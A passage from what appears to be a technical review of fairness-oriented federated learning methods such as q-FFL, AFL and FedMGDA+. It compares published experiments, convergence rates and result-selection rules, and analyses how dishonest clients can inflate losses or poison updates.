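Later methods usually handle clients that miss a round by using their last updates as estimates of their current gradients. In FedFV, the server goes through the last few rounds from oldest to newest. For each round, it sums the stored updates that conflict with the new direction, then removes the direction's conflict with that sum. FedMDFG includes only absent clients that took part in the previous round. FedLF looks further back. The number of rounds it covers is the number of clients seen so far divided by the number taking part now, which gives ten rounds for 100 known clients and ten participants.

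FedPCD adds one constraint for each client seen in the last $H$ rounds but computes the average from current participants only, so old updates can limit the step without being averaged into it. With 100 clients, 10% participating per round and $H = 10$, the constraints cover about 69 clients on average, compared with 10 without the history. When clients differ a lot, the history improves results more than the rest of the method does. On the most skewed CIFAR-10 split, FedPCD without the history was only slightly better than FedAvg.

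Storing updates works less well when the clients are phones. If 1,000 out of a million phones take part in each round, a window of ten past rounds covers about 1% of them, and the server has to store roughly 10,000 updates, each the size of the model. A longer window would cover more phones, but with older updates, which may no longer match the clients' gradients. As with FedMGDA+, the server also needs access to each update separately, which Irshaid and colleagues list as a limitation.

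### Clients as objectives or tasks as objectives

The name "federated multi-objective learning" is used for two problems. The first, which all the methods above address, is how one model serves different clients. In the second, the clients share several tasks, as when hospitals want a single model to predict both readmission and length of stay. Hartmann and colleagues propose reserving the name for the second problem and calling the first "multi-objective federated learning", but many papers don't follow this convention.

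With $S$ tasks and $m$ clients, the second problem is to minimise the list

$$\big(f_1(w), \dots, f_S(w)\big), \qquad f_s(w) = \frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m f_{s,k}(w)$$

where $f_{s,k}$ is client $k$'s loss on task $s$. Each objective is already an average over clients, which hides how evenly the loss is divided among them, so a method can find a good compromise between tasks and still serve some clients badly.

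FSMGDA, a 2023 algorithm, applies MGDA to tasks instead of clients. Each client trains separately on each task and sends one update per task. The server averages each task's updates over the clients and then applies MGDA to these averages. The resulting direction is chosen to avoid raising any task's average loss, but it can still raise the loss of individual clients. FedCMOO, from 2024, is a similar method in which the amount of communication does not grow with the number of tasks.

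*A Momentum-Based Variance-Reduced Algorithm for Federated Multiobjective Optimization* (Zhao, You and colleagues, 2026) improves the convergence rate for this problem. At each local step, a client evaluates the same example on its current model and on the previous round's shared model, and uses the difference to correct the last combined gradient. This reduces the noise from small samples. However, each message must carry one vector per task, and the analysis assumes that all clients take part in every round.

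In *Federated Multi-Objective Learning with Controlled Pareto Frontiers*, Rao, Li and colleagues (2025) try to combine task balancing with client fairness. They argue that balancing tasks alone does not ensure fairness between clients. Their method, CR-FMOL, uses each client's total loss over its tasks as an objective and keeps the vector of client losses within a cone around the direction in which all losses are equal, much as FedMDFG limits an angle.

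The rates below give how fast the average, over $T$ rounds, of a squared gradient length shrinks:

| Method | Objectives | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| FSMGDA (2023) and FedCMOO (2024) | Tasks | $1/\sqrt{T}$ |
| Zhao and colleagues (2026) | Tasks | $1/T^{2/3}$ |
| CR-FMOL (2025) | Clients, through their total loss over tasks | $1/\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors |
| CRAFT (2026) | Average loss, with set progress for each client | $1/\sqrt{T}$ |
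| FedPCD (2026) | Average loss, with minimum progress for each client | $1/T$ |

Making the measure 100 times smaller takes 10,000 times as many rounds at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$, 1,000 times as many at $1/T^{2/3}$ and 100 times as many at $1/T$. But the methods measure different gradients. The task methods use the shortest weighted average of the task gradients, which gives no information about individual clients, while CRAFT and FedPCD use the gradient of the average loss.

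FedPCD's faster rate depends largely on its assumption of exact gradients. Plain MGDA with exact gradients has the same rate, since the square of Fliege, Vaz and Vicente's bound on the length of its shortest direction is a constant over $T$. The $1/\sqrt{T}$ and $1/T^{2/3}$ rates for tasks hold with noisy gradients from small samples. Irshaid and colleagues describe their comparison with CRAFT as one between upper bounds under different conditions.

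The convergence results for the other client-based methods are weaker. Wang and colleagues prove convergence for FedFV only when the losses are convex, and with more than two clients they also assume that its direction stays within 60° of the plain average gradient. *AdaFed* has convergence theorems much like those for FedMGDA+, with the same demanding condition on sampled clients. Neither paper gives a convergence rate.

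## Do these methods even out accuracy, and what does it cost on average?

The theorems about these methods concern training losses, so only experiments can show how well a finished model works for each client on new data, and their results conflict. Li and colleagues found that q-FFL made accuracy more even on all four of their datasets, most of all on real sensor data, and lowered average accuracy by less than two percentage points at worst. Kharaghani, Dadras and Löfstedt (2025), in *Fairness Regularization in Federated Learning*, ran q-FFL on four image datasets and in most settings got almost the same results as with FedAvg. All the clients in these comparisons were honest.

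### The original q-FFL experiments

Three of Li and colleagues' four datasets are split by where the data came from, with one client per sensor, Twitter account or Shakespearean role. They generated the fourth and gave each client its own labelling rule, so the same input can have different correct labels on different clients.

| Dataset | Clients | Mean examples per client | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
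| Synthetic | 100 | 127 | Linear classifier |
| Vehicle | 23 | 1,899 | Linear support vector machine |
| Sent140 | 1,101 | 53 | LSTM (a recurrent network for text) |
| Shakespeare | 31 | 3,749 | LSTM |

Ten clients took part in each round, and each made one pass over its data. Li and colleagues kept a tenth of each client's data for testing and another tenth for choosing $q$, and they averaged the results over five random splits. They also tested a simpler remedy, sampling all clients equally often instead of in proportion to how much data they have.

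| Dataset | Method | Average | Worst 10% | Best 10% | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | FedAvg | 80.8% | 18.8% | 100.0% | 724 |
| | Equal sampling | 82.2% | 30.0% | 100.0% | 525 |
| | q-FFL, $q=1$ | 79.0% | 31.1% | 100.0% | 472 |
| Vehicle | FedAvg | 87.3% | 43.0% | 95.7% | 291 |
| | Equal sampling | 86.8% | 45.4% | 95.4% | 267 |
| | q-FFL, $q=5$ | 87.7% | 69.9% | 94.0% | 48 |
| Sent140 | FedAvg | 65.1% | 15.9% | 100.0% | 697 |
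| | Equal sampling | 66.6% | 21.1% | 100.0% | 560 |
| | q-FFL, $q=1$ | 66.5% | 23.0% | 100.0% | 509 |
| Shakespeare | FedAvg | 51.1% | 39.7% | 72.9% | 82 |
| | Equal sampling | 50.9% | 41.0% | 70.6% | 71 |
| | q-FFL, $q=0.001$ | 52.1% | 42.1% | 69.0% | 54 |

The best evidence for q-FFL comes from the Vehicle dataset. Accuracy rose 27 points for the worst-served sensors and fell less than two points for the best-served, and the average did not fall. On the synthetic data, accuracy rose 12 points for the worst tenth of clients, and the average fell by 1.8 points. Li and colleagues report an average 45% reduction in variance across the four datasets, but the reduction was 84% on Vehicle and 27% to 35% on the other three.

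Equal sampling, which doesn't use clients' losses, achieved 79% of q-FFL's reduction in variance on the synthetic data and 73% on Sent140, but only 39% on Shakespeare and 10% on Vehicle. On the synthetic data, its average accuracy was also 3.2 points higher than q-FFL's, and its worst-10% accuracy was only 1.1 points lower. It is probably the first method to try for more even accuracy. However, it can overfit to clients with little data. On Shakespeare, its accuracy was more even than q-FFL's on the training data but less even on the test data.

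The Shakespeare result is weak evidence for q-FFL. At $q = 0.001$ the weights are almost the same as FedAvg's, as calculated earlier, so reweighting can hardly have cut the variance by a third. The drop from 82 ± 41 for FedAvg to 54 ± 27 for q-FFL could be due to chance, given those spreads. q-FedAvg also takes slightly different steps from FedAvg when $q$ is above zero, which may have contributed.

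Chance hides some of q-FFL's effect on Sent140. Users have about five test tweets on average, so chance alone would produce a variance of about 440 in their accuracies if the model were right two-thirds of the time for everyone. Much of the variance of 509 that remains under q-FFL is therefore probably due to chance, and the part that reflects real differences between users fell by more than 27%.

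q-FFL acts on training losses, and it evened out training accuracy more than test accuracy. On the training data, variance fell by about half on three datasets and by 84% on Vehicle. The average cost was larger there too, at 2.8 points on the synthetic data, 1.6 on Sent140 and 6.0 on Shakespeare.

### What the average costs as q grows

The small cost in the table is partly a result of how Li and colleagues chose $q$. They tried nine values from 0.001 to 15 and kept the one that reduced variance most while changing average accuracy by no more than 1% on the validation data. Their finding is that such a value existed for each dataset. That is useful to know, but it does not mean that q-FFL is free at other values. For the synthetic data they published a range:

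| $q$ | Average | Worst 10% | Best 10% | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.8% | 18.8% | 100.0% | 724 |
| 0.1 | 81.1% | 22.1% | 100.0% | 666 |
| 1 | 79.0% | 31.1% | 100.0% | 472 |
| 2 | 74.7% | 32.2% | 99.9% | 410 |
| 5 | 67.2% | 30.0% | 94.3% | 369 |

Raising $q$ to 1 looks worthwhile, since accuracy rises by 12 points for the worst tenth of clients and falls by 1.8 points on average. Raising it from 1 to 2 lowers the average by another 4.3 points and adds only 1.1 points for the worst tenth.

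As $q$ rises from 2 to 5, accuracy falls on average and for both the worst and best tenths of clients, but the variance also falls because the well-served clients lose the most. Measures that account for the general level of accuracy show it becoming less even. The angle that FedMDFG uses to measure unevenness, applied here to accuracies, rises from 15.6° to 16.3°. By variance alone, $q = 5$ would be the fairest model in the table, though the worst-served clients would be better off with $q = 2$ or even $q = 1$.

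The change in average accuracy also depends on whether the average weights test examples or clients equally. The averages above weight examples equally. On the synthetic data, q-FFL lowered that average by 1.8 points but lowered the average over clients by only 1.0. On Shakespeare, q-FFL raised the average over examples from 51.1% to 52.1% and lowered the average over clients from 61.4% to 60.0%. The rise is about three times the variation between random splits, but the fall is within that variation and may be due to chance.

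Li and colleagues also tried to avoid the trade-off by training one model for each of eight values of $q$ and letting every client keep the one that does best on its own validation data. On Vehicle, this gave an average accuracy of 88.5%, with 70.0% for the worst tenth of clients and 95.8% for the best tenth, so the best-served sensors did no worse than under FedAvg. The method takes eight times the training and communication, and clients no longer all share a single model.

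### How much the clients differ

A method for evening out accuracy can do little when the clients are alike. To test this, Li and colleagues generated synthetic data for 100 clients at each of three levels of difference between clients. At the lowest level, every client draws its examples from the same distribution.

| Difference between clients | Method | Average | Worst 10% | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
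| None | FedAvg | 89.2% | 70.9% | 85 |
| | q-FFL, $q=1$ | 89.0% | 70.3% | 88 |
| Moderate | FedAvg | 83.0% | 36.8% | 452 |
| | q-FFL, $q=1$ | 82.7% | 43.5% | 362 |
| Large | FedAvg | 82.6% | 25.5% | 618 |
| | q-FFL, $q=1$ | 82.2% | 31.9% | 484 |

When clients differed from one another, q-FFL raised accuracy for the worst-performing tenth by six or seven points and lowered average accuracy by less than half a point. The gains were smaller with 50 clients than with 100. When those 50 clients differed most, accuracy for the worst tenth rose by only 2.3 points, from 36.8% to 39.1%.

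The rows for identical clients give a baseline. No client is at a disadvantage there, but the worst tenth of clients still scores 18 points below the average because each client has few test examples. If these clients had about 13 each, as in the main synthetic dataset, chance alone would give a variance of about 75, close to the 85 that FedAvg produced. Many papers report worst-10% accuracy without such a baseline, and some of the gap they show will also be due to chance.

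### q-FFL against AFL

AFL trains for the worst-off client, so it should give that client the best results. Li and colleagues compared it with q-FFL on the two small datasets that Mohri and colleagues had used, with the same logistic regression model. Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, is split among three clients, each with one kind of garment. The Adult census data is split between two clients, one with the records of people with doctorates and the other with everyone else's. Li and colleagues favoured AFL by having every client take part in every round and by tuning AFL for the accuracy of the client with the highest loss.

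| | Average | Shirts | Pullovers | T-shirts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 78.8% | 66.0% | 84.5% | 85.9% |
| AFL | 77.8% | 71.4% | 81.0% | 82.1% |
| q-FFL, $q=5$ | 77.8% | 74.2% | 78.9% | 80.4% |
| q-FFL, $q=15$ | 77.1% | 74.7% | 77.9% | 78.7% |

| | Average | Doctorate | No doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 83.2% | 69.9% | 83.3% |
| AFL | 82.5% | 73.0% | 82.6% |
| q-FFL, $q=0.01$ | 82.6% | 74.1% | 82.7% |
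| q-FFL, $q=2$ | 82.3% | 74.4% | 82.4% |

In the clothing data, raising accuracy for one client can lower it for others. Shirts look like pullovers and T-shirts, so a model that labels more ambiguous images as shirts misclassifies more of the other two. At $q=15$, the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-served clients is 4 points, compared with 20 under FedAvg. Accuracy rises 8.7 points for shirts but falls 6.6 for pullovers and 7.2 for T-shirts.

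In the census data, going from FedAvg to $q=2$ raises accuracy by 4.5 points for people with doctorates and lowers it by 0.9 points for everyone else. But only 413 of the 32,561 people in the dataset have doctorates, so the change means about 19 more correct predictions for them and about 290 fewer for everyone else. Whether that is fair depends on whether one counts people or, as client-level fairness does, clients.

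q-FFL beat AFL at AFL's own aim, on both datasets. In theory this should not happen, because AFL minimises the worst loss exactly and q-FFL only approaches that as $q$ grows. But AFL's guarantee concerns training loss after enough steps, whereas the comparison uses test accuracy after a fixed number of rounds. AFL was also much less stable, with an error of ±4.2 points on shirts against ±0.3 for q-FFL. Li and colleagues suspect that AFL converges slowly because its objective is not smooth: the client with the highest loss can change abruptly from one step to the next. The gap in speed widened when they moved from three clients to the 23 Vehicle sensors.

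Hu and colleagues later ran the same census split with their own implementation and found almost no difference between the methods:

| | Average | Doctorate | No doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFL | 83.26% | 77.90% | 83.32% |
| q-FedAvg, $q=0.1$ | 83.44% | 76.46% | 83.52% |
| q-FedAvg, $q=5$ | 83.26% | 76.80% | 83.33% |
| FedMGDA+ | 83.24% | 76.58% | 83.32% |

The reported accuracies for the doctorate group are consistent with a test set of 181 people, so AFL's 1.3-point lead over FedMGDA+ is a difference of two or three people. Raising $q$ from 0.1 to 5 greatly changes the weights, but it changed the doctorate group's accuracy by only a third of a point. A fairness benchmark with one client this small can reveal only very large effects.

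### FedMGDA+ on CIFAR-10

The main fairness test of FedMGDA+ used the same 100 CIFAR-10 clients as Hu and colleagues' measurements of participants' losses. Each client had 50 test images, and the model was a small convolutional network. Hu and colleagues report that FedMGDA+ had the highest average accuracy of all the methods and a spread of accuracy across clients comparable with q-FedAvg's. Its spread was also smaller than that of FedAvg-n, which is FedAvg with updates of unit length.

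This comparison uses the runs with the best average accuracy for each method. For q-FedAvg, which was tested with values of $q$ up to 10, those runs used $q = 0.5$ when clients trained in small batches and $q = 0.1$ when they used all their data at once. If one client's loss is four times another's, $q = 0.5$ doubles its relative weight and $q = 0.1$ raises it by 15%. The comparison therefore shows that FedMGDA+ makes accuracy about as even across clients as a mild version of q-FFL does. It doesn't show how even accuracy would be under a version of q-FFL tuned for evenness.

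Step size made a large difference to FedMGDA+ itself. In the small-batch experiments, Hu and colleagues varied the server's step size and how far it shrank over training:

| Method | Step size | Final step as a share of the first | Average | Standard deviation | Worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MGDA | | | 67.6% | 21.0 | 23.0% |
| FedMGDA+ | 1.0 | 1/10 | 69.9% | 14.3 | 42.4% |
| FedMGDA+ | 1.5 | 1/10 | 71.2% | 13.7 | 44.5% |
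| FedMGDA+ | 1.0 | 1/40 | 68.7% | 17.2 | 34.4% |
| FedMGDA+ | 1.5 | 1/40 | 71.1% | 13.5 | 46.5% |

Only the step size changes between the last two rows, yet the worst 5% of clients gain 12 points. A researcher could easily create a gap that large by giving a rival method a slightly wrong step size. The gain also suggests that some of the unevenness comes from incomplete training, because the model may learn to serve clients with unusual data last.

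Plain MGDA does much worse than FedMGDA+ for the worst-served clients, which is consistent with MGDA's bias towards short gradients. Normalising the updates removes that bias and may account for most of the improvement. FedAvg-n normalises updates without searching for a common descent direction, and one of its runs had a standard deviation of 13.6 points, as low as the best FedMGDA+ runs.

Hu and colleagues also varied the weight limit $\epsilon$ between 0 (FedAvg) and 1 (plain MGDA). FedAvg had the lowest average training loss, as expected, since it minimises that loss. With heterogeneous data, however, some intermediate values of $\epsilon$ gave higher average test accuracy than FedAvg. So a little protection for individual clients need not reduce average test accuracy, at least on this dataset.

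FedMGDA+ consistently raised the loss of fewer participating clients per round than the other methods, but its final model's accuracy was no more even across clients than q-FedAvg's. The number of clients whose loss rises doesn't reflect the size of each change or include the 90% of clients absent from the round, so a method can do well on this measure and still end with the same clients having low accuracy.

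### A retest on four image datasets

Kharaghani and colleagues compared q-FFL with FedAvg on four image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar pictures in 100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet. They split each dataset among clients using a Dirichlet distribution at $\alpha = 0.05$, 0.1 and 0.5, and ran each of the twelve settings with five random starting points. All clients took part in every round.

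They also tested two methods that add a penalty to the average loss $F$. FairLoss penalises the variance of the client losses, which makes it a close relative of q-FFL at $q=1$. FairGrad, their own proposal, penalises differences between the clients' gradients:

$$\min_w \; F(w) + \frac{\gamma}{2m}\sum_{k=1}^m \lVert \nabla F_k(w) - \nabla F(w)\rVert^2$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. Each cell below gives average test accuracy followed by the variance across clients. The paper does not give units for the variance, so its values can be compared only with each other.

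| Dataset | $\alpha$ | FedAvg | q-FFL | FairGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.05 | 94.4%, 0.07 | 95.0%, 0.06 | 94.3%, 0.05 |
| | 0.1 | 94.1%, 0.08 | 94.1%, 0.08 | 94.1%, 0.08 |
| | 0.5 | 89.0%, 0.05 | 89.1%, 0.05 | 89.1%, 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 90.3%, 1.16 | 90.1%, 1.14 | 92.2%, 0.73 |
| | 0.1 | 84.9%, 1.50 | 84.6%, 1.52 | 86.7%, 1.11 |
| | 0.5 | 69.4%, 0.75 | 70.4%, 0.65 | 72.6%, 0.62 |
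| CIFAR-100 | 0.05 | 67.0%, 0.88 | 66.4%, 0.90 | 68.9%, 0.82 |
| | 0.1 | 66.7%, 0.96 | 67.7%, 0.86 | 69.4%, 0.91 |
| | 0.5 | 66.4%, 0.92 | 67.2%, 0.92 | 70.5%, 0.86 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.05 | 59.0%, 0.47 | 58.8%, 0.56 | 62.1%, 0.52 |
| | 0.1 | 59.4%, 0.53 | 59.3%, 0.56 | 62.2%, 0.56 |
| | 0.5 | 59.4%, 0.44 | 59.7%, 0.47 | 60.0%, 0.44 |

q-FFL's variance is lower than FedAvg's in four settings, higher in five and the same in three. Most of the differences are within the margin of error. The clearest gain is on CIFAR-10 at $\alpha = 0.5$, where q-FFL is better on both measures. The clearest loss is on Tiny ImageNet at $\alpha = 0.05$, where the variance rises from 0.47 to 0.56 with errors of 0.01 and 0.02. Average accuracy differs by about a point at most, in either direction.

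FairLoss also stayed close to FedAvg, although it penalises unevenness directly. On CIFAR-10 at $\alpha=0.05$, its variance was 1.14, the same as q-FFL's. FairGrad did better, but mostly on average accuracy, which rose by as much as four points. On Tiny ImageNet, it raised the average in all three settings but never lowered the variance. It also requires a lot of computation, since clients must compute second derivatives of their losses.

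A later version of the paper, *FAIRVAR*, adds AFL to the comparison. AFL's variance was higher than FedAvg's in all twelve settings, though sometimes by less than the margin of error. Training for the worst client can easily increase variance on test data, because Dirichlet splits leave some clients with very few images. If one of these clients has the highest training loss, AFL shifts the model towards a few examples that may not represent even that client.

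Kharaghani and colleagues argue that when clients' data distributions are identical, a model that minimises the average loss also satisfies, in expectation, the stationarity conditions of the penalised objectives, so the penalties change nothing. This agrees with the synthetic test of identical clients. Their proof treats a client's gradient as unrelated to how far its loss is from the average, which is not true in general, but the error shrinks as the clients' datasets grow.

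Their CIFAR-10 results call for caution. FedAvg's average accuracy is 90% in the most skewed setting and 69% in the least skewed one, but a single shared model would be expected to do worse with more skew, as Hsu and colleagues found on the same dataset. The tests may have used each client's copy of the model after local training, which would explain the pattern because a client with one or two classes can quickly learn to guess them. If so, the figures would partly measure how well clients adapt the shared model, and differences between ways of training it would look smaller than they are.

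### Why the results disagree

Researchers choose which run to report by different rules, and the choice alone can decide whether a fairness method looks strong, weak or costly. Hu and colleagues took the highest average accuracy. Li and colleagues took the lowest variance among runs whose average stayed close to FedAvg's. Kharaghani and colleagues maximised

$$\bar a - 1.96\sqrt{\frac{v}{s}}$$

where $\bar a$ is the average validation accuracy, $v$ the variance across clients and $s$ the number of random starting points. With $s = 5$, each point of standard deviation counts as much as 0.88 points of average accuracy. The formula has an odd consequence. With 20 starting points the figure would be 0.44, so running the experiment more often makes evenness matter less.

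Applied to the five values of $q$ that Li and colleagues published for the synthetic data, the rules pick different models:

| Rule | $q$ | Average | Worst 10% | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 0.1 | 81.1% | 22.1% | 666 |
| Lowest variance with average within 1% of FedAvg's | 0.1 | 81.1% | 22.1% | 666 |
| Average minus 0.88 standard deviations | 1 | 79.0% | 31.1% | 472 |
| Highest worst-10% accuracy | 2 | 74.7% | 32.2% | 410 |
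| Lowest variance | 5 | 67.2% | 30.0% | 369 |

The table uses test accuracies averaged over examples. Li and colleagues applied their rule to validation data and got $q = 1$. A researcher could accurately report from the same experiment either that q-FFL barely changes anything or that it lowers accuracy by 14 points.

The range of $q$ values searched also matters. Kharaghani and colleagues searched values from 0.0001 to 10. If reweighting does not help on the validation data, such a search can pick a tiny $q$, which makes q-FFL nearly identical to FedAvg, so their results match. Their algorithm may also differ from the original. As they write it, each client trains on the reweighted objective and the server then weights the result by the loss again, whereas in q-FedAvg clients train on their ordinary loss. This difference may only be a notation error.

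The models probably matter most. Li and colleagues' models, trained with FedAvg, reached only 70% to 88% accuracy on their training data. A model that cannot fit every client has to fit some better than others, and $q$ determines which. This happens on Vehicle, where one linear model serves 23 different sensors, and on the synthetic data, where clients' labels conflict. A larger network trained on consistently labelled images can often fit every client's training data, and then changing $q$ makes little difference. Its accuracy on new images still varies between clients, but reweighting training losses does little to change that. If this explanation is right, q-FFL should help most when the model is small and clients need different models, and least on the Dirichlet splits of image datasets that most papers use.

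Another reason for caution is that some of these results come from the people who proposed the winning method. This is true of the tests in which q-FFL came out ahead of AFL, those in which FedMGDA+ had the best average, and those in which FairGrad did best. This need not involve bad faith, since people know how to tune their own method and tend to pick datasets on which the problem it solves is visible. Results that researchers report against their own interest deserve more weight. Examples are the synthetic data on which equal sampling had a higher average than q-FFL, and the CIFAR-10 split on which Irshaid and colleagues found that FedPCD, without its memory of absent clients, was only slightly better than FedAvg.

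All three groups simulated their clients on a few graphics processors and used small models. The most modern was MobileNetV2, an image network compact enough for phones, which Kharaghani and colleagues used for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Their study covered only images, and every client took part in every round. To choose $q$, an operator needs to know how accuracy varies between clients, which would be harder to measure on real phones than in these simulations. If each phone can spare only five examples for validation, as in Sent140, most of the variation the operator sees will be due to chance.

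## How dishonest clients can exploit each rule

The clients in all the experiments so far were honest. A dishonest client can exploit whatever the server's rule relies on. q-FFL sets a client's influence by its loss, which the client computes itself and can misreport. FedMGDA+ ignores losses and uses the directions of the clients' updates, and a client can send an update in any direction.

### Kinds of attack

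In loss inflation, a client makes its loss look larger than it is by adding a constant or multiplying by a factor. Multiplying has a greater effect, because a client that trains on ten times its loss also gets ten times the gradient.

Other attacks work through the data or the update. In *Ditto*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2021) tested three common ones: training on random labels, sending random numbers instead of an update, and model replacement, in which a client scales up a harmful update until it outweighs the rest. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) describes two more. In label flipping, a client with $L$ classes changes each label $l$ to $L - l - 1$, so in digit recognition it labels 0s as 9s and 1s as 8s. In sign flipping, a client reverses its gradient at every local step, which raises its loss. Neither attack requires knowledge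 of other clients.

*ProDiGy* (2025) assumes that malicious clients coordinate and know the server's rule and every honest update. They can then send harmful updates that look ordinary. In the Min-Max attack, for example, the malicious update is no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. The ALIE ("a little is enough") attack shifts each parameter by a small multiple of the spread among honest clients.

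A server that monitors only losses will miss some dishonest clients. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) notes that clients who send reversed gradients with ordinary losses do not stand out at first.

### Inflating a loss under q-FFL

Suppose ten clients take part with equal $p_k$ and gradients of equal length, and each has a loss of 1. One of them pretends that its loss is 10. Its share of the total weight depends on $q$ and on how it lies:

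| $q$ | Adds 9 to its loss | Multiplies its loss by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 53% |
| 1 | 53% | 92% |
| 2 | 92% | 99% |

In the first column only the weight $F_k^q$ changes, so the share is $10/(9 + 10)$ at $q = 1$ and $100/(9 + 100)$ at $q = 2$. In the second column the gradient is also ten times as long, so multiplying raises the share even at $q = 0$ (FedAvg).

A client that adds a constant to its reported loss gains a larger share as training lowers the true losses. If all the true losses fall to 0.1, a client that adds 9 reports 9.1, and its share at $q = 1$ rises from 53% to 91%. If the client instead multiplies its loss by ten, its share stays at 53%.

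Having many participants doesn't help much, because a dishonest client can just claim a larger loss. With 999 honest clients at a loss of 1, a client gets half the weight by claiming a loss of $999^{1/q}$. That is 999 at $q = 1$, about 32 at $q = 2$ and only about 4 at $q = 5$, the value that gave the best results on the Vehicle data. A loss four times the average need not look suspicious when clients' data differ. At $q = 0.1$, however, a client that claims a loss of 10 among nine honest clients at 1 gets only 12% of the weight, and Hu and colleagues grant that the problem is milder when $q$ is small. AFL is the worst case, since the client that claims the highest loss gets all the weight.

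In q-FedAvg, the step formula limits the damage a client can do by falsifying only its loss. As the claimed loss grows, the other clients' updates lose their influence, and the new shared model approaches the one the attacker trained locally. The damage then depends on the attacker's data. But the server receives only $\Delta_k$ and $h_k$, and a client that falsifies these directly faces no such limit.

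A server could try to recognise false losses from each client's history of reported losses. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (Bhaskar, B and V P, 2026) reduces a client's weight if its reported loss changes by an unusually large percentage between rounds, or hardly changes while still high. This may catch a client that adds a constant to its loss, because the constant makes the percentage changes smaller. It can't catch a client that multiplies its loss by ten from the first round, because the percentage changes stay the same. In the paper's test, with five clients on handwritten digits, accuracy under attack was 84% with the defence and 41% with FedAvg. However, FedAvg doesn't use reported losses, so false reports alone cannot explain the 41%.

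### Bad data that needs no lie

Loss weighting can also amplify an attack by a client that reports its loss truthfully. No model can predict random labels, so a client with such labels has a high loss throughout training, averaging at least 2.3 for cross-entropy with ten classes. If honest clients have a loss of 0.3, tilting at $t = 1$ gives each client with random labels at least seven times the weight of an honest one. If a fifth of the clients have random labels, together they hold about 65% of the weight.

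Li, Hu and colleagues compared ordinary averaging with tilting at $t = 1$ on Fashion-MNIST and on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. The figures are average test accuracy on the honest clients:

| Attack | Malicious clients | Fashion-MNIST, averaging | Fashion-MNIST, tilting | FEMNIST, averaging | FEMNIST, tilting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 91.1% | 90.9% | 80.4% | 80.9% |
| Random labels | 20% | 89.7% | 75.1% | 77.3% | 63.6% |
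| Random labels | 50% | 85.5% | 63.7% | 72.7% | 56.2% |
| Random updates | 20% | 90.0% | 73.1% | 77.4% | 44.0% |
| Model replacement | 10% | 75.3% | 65.3% | 51.7% | 35.3% |
| Model replacement | 20% | 55.1% | 60.1% | 31.4% | 29.9% |

Tilting matched averaging when every client was honest. When a fifth of the clients trained on random labels, tilting lost about 14 more points of accuracy than averaging did on both datasets, and its accuracy fell further as $t$ rose from 1 to 5. Model replacement hurt both methods badly, though tilting did better than averaging in one case.

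The evidence on q-FFL itself is harder to interpret. *FUSE* (2026), which proposes a way to screen updates for q-FFL, also tested the algorithm without screening. Accuracy fell to 2.1% in every run when malicious clients sent random updates, and averaged 75% under reversed updates, 54% under ALIE and 44% under Min-Max. But it averaged only 64% with no attack, with a standard deviation of 34.5 points. This would fit four runs at about 79% and one at 2.1%, so the attacks may not have caused every failure in the other tests.

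### The FedMGDA+ reply

Hu and colleagues designed FedMGDA+ so that a client gains nothing by inflating its loss. Adding a constant to the loss does not change the gradient, and normalising the updates cancels any factor by which the client multiplies the loss.

Without normalisation, MGDA has the opposite weakness to q-FFL, because the shortest weighted average lies closer to the shorter gradients. When the clients' gradients are perpendicular, each weight is proportional to $1/\lVert g_k \rVert^2$. Ten such clients with gradients of length 1 each get a weight of 10%. If one of them multiplies its loss by ten, its weight drops to 0.1%. If it divides its loss by ten, its weight rises to 92%, and the step shrinks from a length of 0.32 to 0.10. A client that sends an update of zero stops training for everyone, because zero is then the shortest average. A dishonest client therefore gains influence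 under plain MGDA by making its loss look smaller, and normalising also prevents this.

Some later methods lost part of this protection by using losses again. In AdaFed with $\gamma = 1$, each participant's loss falls at a rate proportional to the loss it reports. If client 1 in the two-client example reports a loss of 20 when its true loss is 0.5, its loss falls ten times as fast as client 2's, rather than a quarter as fast. Both losses still fall if the step is small enough, so lying does less harm than under q-FFL. FedFV, FedMDFG and FedLF also use reported losses.

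### Testing the reply

Hu and colleagues tested both kinds of inflation, each with one malicious client that took part in every round. For added bias they used the Adult census split again, with the doctorate client, which has only 413 records, as the attacker, since an underrepresented client has the most obvious reason to cheat. Each run lasted 500 rounds, and the figures are test accuracies averaged over five runs:

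| Method | Bias added | Doctorate, honest | Doctorate, attack | No doctorate, honest | No doctorate, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFL | 1 | 77.90% | 74.25% | 83.32% | 81.94% |
| q-FedAvg, $q = 5$ | 10,000 | 76.80% | 73.48% | 83.33% | 81.16% |
| q-FedAvg, $q = 2$ | 10,000 | 76.46% | 75.69% | 83.38% | 82.58% |
| q-FedAvg, $q = 0.1$ | 10,000 | 76.46% | 76.80% | 83.52% | 83.43% |
| FedMGDA+ | any | 76.58% | 76.58% | 83.32% | 83.32% |

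The biases for q-FedAvg are so large because Hu and colleagues' version uses each client's total loss instead of its average, and the larger client has about 25,700 training records. A bias of 1,000 made almost no difference at any $q$.

As the calculation above suggests, the attack worked better at larger $q$. At $q = 5$ it brought the model close to one trained only on the doctorate client's data, which scores 72.82% on that client and 81.14% on the other. FedMGDA+ has the same figures with and without the attack because adding a constant to a loss doesn't change its gradient, so its row illustrates the algebra but isn't separate evidence for it.

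The attacker's own accuracy also fell, by 3.3 points at $q = 5$ (about six people in the test set), because a model trained on so few records is worse even for the people in them. A client that wanted a better model for itself would have done better to tell the truth. The other client lost 2.2 points. This attack was mild because the attacker's records were genuine. With deliberately wrong labels, the same inflation could have ruined the model.

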